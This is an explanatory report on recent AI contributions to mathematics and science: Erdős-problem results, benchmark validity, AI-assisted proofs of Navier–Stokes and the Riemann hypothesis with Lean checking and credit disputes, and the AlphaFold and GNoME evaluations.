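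The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, falls between the two tests. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten of these, writing ordinary proofs for expert referees, and seven of the ten received at least one passing grade. Ten problems is a very small sample, and counting a pass by any of four systems is generous. Still, the result suggests that the Erdős problems are so much harder mainly because nobody knew a proof, rather than because the systems had to write a full proof without a published answer to copy.

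### The October 2025 announcement

All of this assumes that the problems were open, but a problem listed as open on Bloom's website may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on others. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had worked out new proofs. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and other OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature.

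*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gave the corrected version in November. Its chapter on the Erdős problems, by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, credits GPT-5 with "locating previously published solutions" to ten problems and finding partial progress on ten more. This was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved. It was a good result for a search tool, and if OpenAI's staff had described it that way at first, no correction would have been needed.

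In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, produced a correct answer to Erdős problem 397. People then noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean had confirmed that the proof was valid, but it doesn't check whether a proof is new.

### Gemini's answers to 700 problems

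Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, counted the failures as well as the successes. In December 2025, this team, led from Google DeepMind, gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia checked its own answers and put forward 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these:

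- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct.
- Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant.

The other 50 correct answers solved an unintended version of the problem, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website had left out a condition, and sometimes Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term. Erdős himself had misstated problem 75 in a paper. The website had copied his wording accurately, and Aletheia solved the problem as written.

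Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia cited a published solution for five of them and apparently found the other three independently. Feng and colleagues found no sign of copying in its reasoning logs for those three, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source. Published answers can be hard to find. The answer to Problem 1089, for example, was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that Erdős had asked the question.

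That left five answers that appeared to be new, or 0.7% of the problems attempted, and three of them settled only part of a problem. The team had earlier counted nine, but the number fell as it consulted more experts and found more old papers. Searching the literature and checking what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the mathematics. The team thought none of the five answers merited a research paper by itself, although the answer to problem 1051 led to a paper with a more general result.

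The study could also have missed good answers, because Aletheia discarded 488 of its own attempts and non-specialists did the first round of human marking quickly. But the study's main conclusion, that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, matched the general view. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also reports that mathematicians regarded the problems AI solved that January as low-hanging fruit.

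### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a result on a question Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart? Points evenly spaced on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős did slightly better, with n raised to a power that is a little above 1 but falls back towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured, and most experts believed, that no arrangement could keep the power above 1 by a fixed amount.

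An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. It showed that for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the extra factor of n^δ does not reach 10 until there are about 10⁷¹ points, but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

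The proof treats each point as a complex number, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has length 1. The aim is to find many numbers of length 1 that can serve as steps between points in the set. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers. In this system, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. The steps come from primes that split in this way.

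The model replaced Erdős's system with ever larger ones, in which a single ordinary prime splits into many mirror-image pairs of factors. The number of ways to pick one factor from each pair grows exponentially with the size of the system. Normally, this gain could be cancelled by two losses, because the numbers in a larger system can be more thinly spread and many combinations of factors do not correspond to an actual number. To prevent that, the model used infinite class field towers, a construction from the 1960s that supplies ever larger systems while limiting both losses.

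In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace the main ideas of the disproof to earlier work by number theorists. Others had already used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues identify letting the systems grow without limit as a new part of the argument.

Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. People chose the collection, but the model seems to have found the proof without mathematical help. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a shorter and more general version. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many other problems the model tried and failed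 to solve, so readers can't calculate its success rate from the announcement.

Noga Alon of Princeton called the proof "an outstanding achievement" and was surprised that the conjecture was false. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, called it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result by an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). OpenAI chose which mathematicians saw the proof early, so the praise calls for some caution. But Bloom had no record of flattering the company, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that he had included the problem in a list of the ten most important Erdős problems in April, before any AI had solved it.

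In Bloom's more measured explanation of the success, a human would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think of using larger number systems and know enough advanced number theory to complete the proof. Live in the Future quotes him as saying that the AI combined "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, he gave "a moderated yes", because the proof shows that number theory has more to offer the field than they had suspected.

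### Did the scores predict the discoveries?

Put side by side, the two records make a good case for benchmarks:

| | Best Tier 4 score | Results on Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | No new solution by a language model alone |
| Late 2025 | 13% or more | Published answers to ten problems, then a few minor new solutions |
| Early 2026 | 38% | More minor solutions |
| May 2026 | 48% | The unit distance conjecture |
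| September 2026 | 97.6%, on the corrected set | Two of Bloom's 68 in one run, five across all attempts |

The discoveries became more important as the scores rose. In December 2025, none of Gemini's best answers to 700 problems merited a paper on its own. Nine months later, Astra solved problems that Bloom had selected in advance as worthy of a good journal. Astra also held the record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks, according to *AI in math*. It was the only one of the five models to solve any of the 68 problems.

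In January 2026, when it launched another set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI described in *FrontierMath* how quickly models had moved from school mathematics to problems meant for top experts, and concluded that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. The forecast was not very bold, since AI had already settled a few minor ones, but within four months it had come true in a way that few mathematicians could dismiss. Anyone who had ignored the scores because tests only contain known answers would have been surprised.

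This is real but loose evidence of predictive validity, because two things that both rise for a year will be correlated whether or not one predicts the other. The number of people trying AI on Erdős problems also rose sharply after October 2025, and more attempts would have produced more solutions even if the models had not improved. The increase in attempts can't explain the unit distance proof, which came from OpenAI's internal testing, but it could explain some of the minor results.

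A better test would compare scores and discoveries for the same systems, but there is little evidence of this kind. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance proof gave no Tier 4 score for the model, so the 48% in the table may not be its score. The five models on FrontierMath Erdős come closest to a fair comparison, but four of them scored zero. One of the four, Claude Fable 5, had already helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a formula built from polynomials can be reversed. A score of zero at $300 per problem therefore doesn't show that a model has nothing to contribute.

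No one could have used the Tier 4 scores to estimate how many discoveries to expect, either. A score of 48% came in the same month as a famous result, while a score of 97.6% was accompanied by a score of 3% on a list of similar problems. From September to the end of October, the number of solved problems among Bloom's 68 rose from five to 17, but a model that had already scored 40 out of 41 on Tier 4 could improve by only one problem. The scores were a useful warning that AI was approaching research mathematics, but they stopped being informative once AI had reached that level.

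FrontierMath Erdős avoids that problem for now, because solving an important open problem is itself a discovery. But it doesn't test choosing what to ask, the part of research that Thomas Wolf complained about. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a theorem) is often much harder than proving it. In both of Epoch AI's tests, a person has already written the statement.

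## Computer-checked proofs of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems moved on from Erdős's questions to the much more famous Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Before that autumn, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September, and a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Both proofs have passed Lean's checks, but specialists have learned little from the first, and nobody yet understands the second.

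### The Navier–Stokes problem, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to liquids and gases. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the total force on it per unit of mass.

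The prize question is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Moving smoothly means that the speed doesn't jump suddenly from one point to the next. Mathematicians call the unlimited growth a blowup or a singularity. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

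According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, mathematicians settled the two-dimensional question decades ago. In three dimensions, the main quantity they can control is the fluid's total energy, which isn't enough to settle it. The energy of a patch of fluid depends on its volume and the square of its speed, so if the speed doubles while the volume shrinks to a quarter, the energy stays the same. Controlling the energy therefore doesn't rule out a flow that keeps speeding up forever in an ever smaller region.

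Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote Clay's official statement of the problem, which gives four ways to win the prize. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth forever when no outside force acts, either in unlimited space (A) or with motion that repeats periodically in space (B). Versions C and D ask for an example of a breakdown in the same two settings, but they allow a smooth outside force. A and C could therefore both be true, because a carefully chosen force might cause a breakdown even if every unforced flow stays smooth.

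OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of Clay's problem description, which say that smooth solutions can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. That would be enough under Clay's rules, but it leaves open whether solutions can break down without a force. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports in *אחרי סערת OpenAI* that some mathematicians objected because they see the unforced case as the central question.

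Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and calculate the force f that would produce it. Usually this force becomes infinite too, which Clay's rules don't allow. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest. The vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

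### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all six still open, plus a few other important problems. Many copies of the model ran at once as agents, divided into groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions stay smooth, while others tried to construct one that blows up.

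One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations without using an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

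The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a million books. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

OpenAI's staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one of them and passed ideas between groups. The agents seem to have done the mathematics, but staff managed this effort more closely than the unit distance proof, which a model wrote in one go. The effort solved one Millennium problem out of six, but that isn't a fair success rate because OpenAI cut short its work on the other five.

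It also cost "millions of dollars", according to OpenAI executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is at least several thousand times the $300 that Epoch AI allowed for each Erdős problem, so benchmark scores at $300 per problem would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI could achieve with this much computing.

### What a Lean check covers

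Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against a few logical axioms. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how reliable that author usually is.

The kernel can have bugs, like any program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. This makes a false step very unlikely to get through in an important proof.

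There are other ways for a Lean file to mislead. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes three:

- The author can add an axiom, which means assuming something instead of proving it.
- The author can leave a placeholder called "sorry" where part of the proof should be, and Lean will let later steps rely on it.
- The formal statement can differ from the problem that mathematicians care about.

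Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, which makes the first of these easy to find. The last is much harder to find, because a person has to judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. Suppose someone wrote version C of the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean but forgot to require a smooth force. Anyone could then "solve" it by choosing a flow that blows up and calculating the force, and Lean would accept the proof. The same thing happened without Lean when Google's Aletheia produced 50 correct answers to questions other than the ones Erdős intended.

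The Lean check of OpenAI's proof quickly persuaded most people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

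### Buckmaster and Alpöge's complaint

The rumours that OpenAI heard were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster in his spare time. They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had seen that the outside force might be used to make solutions blow up. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year on this approach with the help of language models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

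Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, although OpenAI had been racing to match a proof it thought they had. OpenAI learned that they had no proof only when it contacted them on 6 September, after finishing its own. On the evening of 7 September, the pair released rough drafts of three papers on related equations, about 245 pages in all, with a statement by Buckmaster that strongly criticised OpenAI. They held back a fourth result, on a modified form of Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check had not finished. OpenAI published its proof on the morning of 8 September.

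Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing the rumours. They disagree about how much it took from the pair's work.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that both teams used the same broad approach. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was working on it, and he thought it suspicious that OpenAI had arrived at it within days. OpenAI replies that its agents worked on all four versions of the problem, including the two with a force. It adds that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result has no force. Trying every version could plausibly explain how OpenAI found the same approach, but it doesn't rule out that the rumours gave hints.

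The pair had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release. At first it also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Later it said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". According to The Week's *Proof*, Zeynep Tufekci asked in the New York Times whether OpenAI would "even be able to tell". No outsider has confirmed the investigation's findings, and no one has produced evidence that the agents used the drafts.

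**Credit.** OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI effort, offered to let him write the paper announcing the full result, on the conditions that it acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem and that Alpöge not be a co-author. Buckmaster refused. OpenAI now recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

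Even if OpenAI used none of the drafts, it broke an academic custom. Mathematicians consider it bad form to hear about a colleague's promising early results and rush to finish the work first, because people would stop discussing unfinished research if this were accepted. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also deserve some of the credit, because the successful approach began with them. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a Fields Medal winner, emphasised their contribution when he described their results in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). Describing the proof as 88 hours of work by AI leaves out the years people spent working out where to look for it.

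### What mathematicians learned from the proof

OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long, and specialists who believe it is correct have struggled to read it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", but he expects the proof to be useful after serious rewriting.

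The answer to the Navier–Stokes problem has little practical use by itself. Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, that weather forecasters and other users of the equations already know from experience how well their methods work. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the new methods they expected to develop while solving it. Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Even an answer that explains nothing gives people less reason to spend years on the problem.

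Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into something people can understand and use. Mathematicians did this quickly for the unit distance conjecture by simplifying the AI's proof. The Navier–Stokes proof is much longer, and NPR spoke to mathematicians only two weeks after its release. "Learned nothing so far" was a fair summary in September, but it was too early to know how much people would eventually learn from the proof.

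On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Maynard, published a joint letter calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their argument is close to Goodhart's law. A famous problem used to be a good test of whether a field had new ideas, because nobody could solve it without them. If companies aim directly at the answer, solving the problem may no longer show that anyone has understood something new.

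El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* reports the medallists' more specific concern that companies often announce solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work, which could lead to serious plagiarism problems. The medallists also feared that producing true-or-false verdicts in bulk could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. Tim Gowers, who had called the unit distance proof a milestone, did not sign. Tao published Gowers's *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) on his own blog as well.

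OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent mathematics advisory group to help review and publish new results. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL who had signed the letter, joined it. The group could improve how OpenAI writes up proofs and gives credit. The medallists had also objected to the pace of OpenAI's work, but OpenAI said the group would not advise it on that.

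### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, two weeks after creating the group, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that a single model, probably the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, had tried about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was listed as open. Each solution took an average of about three hours' worth of computing, much less than running 10,000 agents on one question.

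OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The model solved about 9% of the problems it tried if each family answers one problem, or about 18% if each manuscript does. Both figures assume that the results are correct. Readers now have better information about how many problems the model tried than they had for the unit distance proof, for which OpenAI had not given the number of failures.

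Some of the results would be extraordinary if they hold up. One concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero, which are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros from a region that gets thinner further up the complex plane. The new result excludes them from a strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who proved this would win "an instant Fields Medal". This result is also one of the few that needed more than one prompt.

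Another improves the theoretical limit on how quickly a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers, an operation that AI models use constantly. For n-by-n tables, the work grows like n³ with the school method and like n^2.25 with the new one. Nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

Some of the manuscripts came without Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three of these by the time Mowshowitz wrote, leaving 719. Three out of 722 can't be taken as the error rate, because specialists had hardly had time to read the rest. Lean proofs also need checking. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people found flaws in some of those OpenAI had published, either because the formal statement did not match the intended problem or because the proof relied on non-standard assumptions. A count of several hundred discoveries is therefore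 provisional, although at least some of the work addressed problems that people had already chosen as important, including several on Thomas Bloom's Erdős list.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 get rarer as numbers get larger, but their spacing is irregular. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a given number. For one million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the given number, which is about as slowly as possible.

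In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of the error to the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. The zeta function's zeros are the inputs for which it gives zero. The trivial zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

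Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He says he set the direction while Claude did much of the technical work. Claude also had a key idea about how long to make a chain of steps called theta lifts, from a branch of number theory that Alpöge doesn't know well. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Their full written argument runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge has not released it. He published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with a four-page note.

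The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit behind the language, backed the joint statement.

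The formal statement was easier to trust than is usual for a new proof because the library already contained one, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the year before. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function except the trivial ones has real part ½. Adding a limit on how far up the line the zeros could be would have reduced it to a result that computers had already confirmed. The checkers used two separate tools to make sure that Alpöge had proved the library's version without such a change.

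Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his checks. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independently written checkers also accepted the proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one called nanoda took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

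News reports from those days disagree about how much outsiders had confirmed, mainly because they appeared at different times or used different standards. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* called the hypothesis unverified on 20 November, which was true that day. Globes reported that the proof's assumptions still needed examination, but Sutherland and the Lean community's checks included looking for extra assumptions. By 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately, but two more runs on the whole proof were unfinished.

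Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. Clay considers a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so the listing does not indicate doubt about the proof. The certified proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions.

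Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, and he said a cynical reading of the timing was mistaken. His employer's financial interest is a good reason to be careful about how he divides the credit between himself and Claude. It matters little to whether the proof is correct, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checks. Nobody can repeat the six weeks of research as directly, because he didn't say which version of Claude he used or publish a procedure others could follow.

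The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge says that he has not mastered all of the mathematics in it, though Rubinstein has published a draft explanation. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and many published results start from that assumption. Those that depend only on the versions Alpöge proved are now secure. But much of the proof's importance will depend on what mathematicians learn from it. Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unknown connection between two fields.

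There may also be a second proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Those mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, it will be harder to say who proved the hypothesis first, because Masullo would have had an earlier but unconfirmed proof.

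Few people expected a proof so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier could not have helped them predict the proof, because models had already solved nearly all of its problems.

### The unforced Navier–Stokes paper

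Also on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a smooth Navier–Stokes flow can blow up, or break down, with no outside force. If the proof is correct, it answers the question OpenAI's proof left open. Globes reports that they published before they had finished editing because they feared someone else would publish first.

Understanding AI wrote that the pair had found a stronger solution than OpenAI's. The pair do claim this, but as of the latest reports nobody outside the team had checked it. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that the pair did not release with the paper.

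Proofs about fluids often need data of this kind. Researchers use a computer to find an approximate solution and then prove that an exact solution must lie close to it. That proof requires strict limits on the numerical error, which other people can verify only if they have the data. The paper says the file will follow, but until it does, even specialists who understand every other step cannot confirm the result.

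## AlphaFold and GNoME as tests of prediction against experiment

Lean can check a proof on a computer, but checking a predicted protein shape or crystal structure requires laboratory measurements. Two older systems from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, show why the timing of those measurements matters. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and independent assessors compared its predictions with measurements that no contestant had seen. In 2023 GNoME predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals, and its developers called them discoveries although nobody had tried to make most of them.

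### CASP and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring one shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists had by then measured the shapes of about 100,000 proteins and knew the amino acid sequences of billions.

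Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers find proteins whose shapes a laboratory has recently solved, or is about to solve, but has not published. They give the teams only the sequences, and the teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers pick targets that are harder than a typical newly solved protein.

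AlphaFold 2 gets many of its clues from evolution, by comparing the target's sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, the amino acids there are probably close to each other, because a change in one has to fit the other. The program combines these clues into estimates for every pair of amino acids. The distances between any three amino acids have to form a possible triangle, so the program uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third. Then it places the whole chain in space and runs the result through the same steps again.

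To score a prediction, the assessors lay it over the measured structure and compare the positions of matching atoms, one per amino acid. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) This measure, a root-mean-square distance, leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. Another measure, GDT_TS, averages the shares of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. AlphaFold 2 scored about 0.88 out of 1 on it across 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

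CASP's design made these scores unusually good evidence. The measured shapes were not public, so they could not have been in AlphaFold's training data. DeepMind did not choose the targets, and every team received the same ones, so no team could report only its successes. The contest also uses new proteins each time, so tuning a program to the previous targets helps only if the improvement carries over to other proteins, which is what biologists want.

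Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold outside the contest on 3,144 protein chains that other researchers had published after its training data ended, leaving out those that closely resembled a protein in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, higher than in CASP. Some of the increase probably comes from scoring whole chains. CASP scores the separately folding parts of a protein one at a time, so it ignores mistakes in how they fit together. AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy for each part of a protein, and across 10,795 chains these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the real accuracy. A biologist studying a protein whose structure hasn't been measured can therefore tell roughly which parts of the prediction to trust.

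Laboratories had solved or were solving each structure that AlphaFold predicted in CASP, so none of those predictions was a discovery. They mattered because they gave people reason to trust AlphaFold's predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured. By 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million such predictions, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

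### Protein motion and drugs

CASP compared each AlphaFold 2 prediction with a measured structure, but many proteins work by moving between several shapes. A pump in a cell's membrane, for example, opens on one side and then the other. A score for one shape is no evidence that the program can predict the others, or how fast the protein moves between them. AlphaFold 2 also left out molecules and ions bound to proteins. For one CASP target, it correctly arranged the amino acids around a zinc ion but left out the ion. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with other molecules, including possible drugs.

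Drug development depends on much more than a protein's shape. Researchers have to pick a protein that affects the disease and find a molecule that binds to it. That molecule must reach the right tissue without poisoning the patient, and must make patients better. An error of 0.96 ångströms in a protein's predicted shape is very weak evidence of success at most of these steps.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold and its successors. Hassabis, who runs it, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026. A drug that entered trials by then would still need years of testing before approval, so it is too early to use approved medicines to judge how much AlphaFold has helped patients.

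### What "stable" means in GNoME

GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) looks for crystals that chemists could make. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported that it had found 2.2 million new stable structures. They judged stability by a calculated energy.

Suppose elements A and B already form two compounds, A₃B with an energy of −0.20 electronvolts per atom and AB₃ with −0.30. Equal amounts of the two contain as much A as B and have an average energy of −0.25. A proposed compound AB counts as stable if its energy is below −0.25, because splitting into the other two would then take energy. At −0.24 it would count as unstable. The convex hull is a graph of the lowest achievable energy for each mixture of elements, and a compound is stable if it lies on the hull.

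Adding a compound can change the hull. All 2.2 million structures were stable relative to the hull from earlier databases, but they also had to be compared with each other, and only 381,000 were on the updated hull. Even their place there is provisional, as Merchant and colleagues acknowledge. GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials from the old hull.

A crystal can exist in a laboratory without being on the hull. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure but lasts indefinitely. Chemists may also have no workable way to make a compound that is on the hull. The calculations apply to absolute zero, but chemists usually make these materials in furnaces.

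GNoME replaced some of the elements in existing crystals, which produced more than a billion candidates. A neural network estimated the energy of each, and the researchers checked the most promising with density functional theory (DFT), a slower method that approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons. They trained the network on the results and repeated the process six times. The share of checked candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

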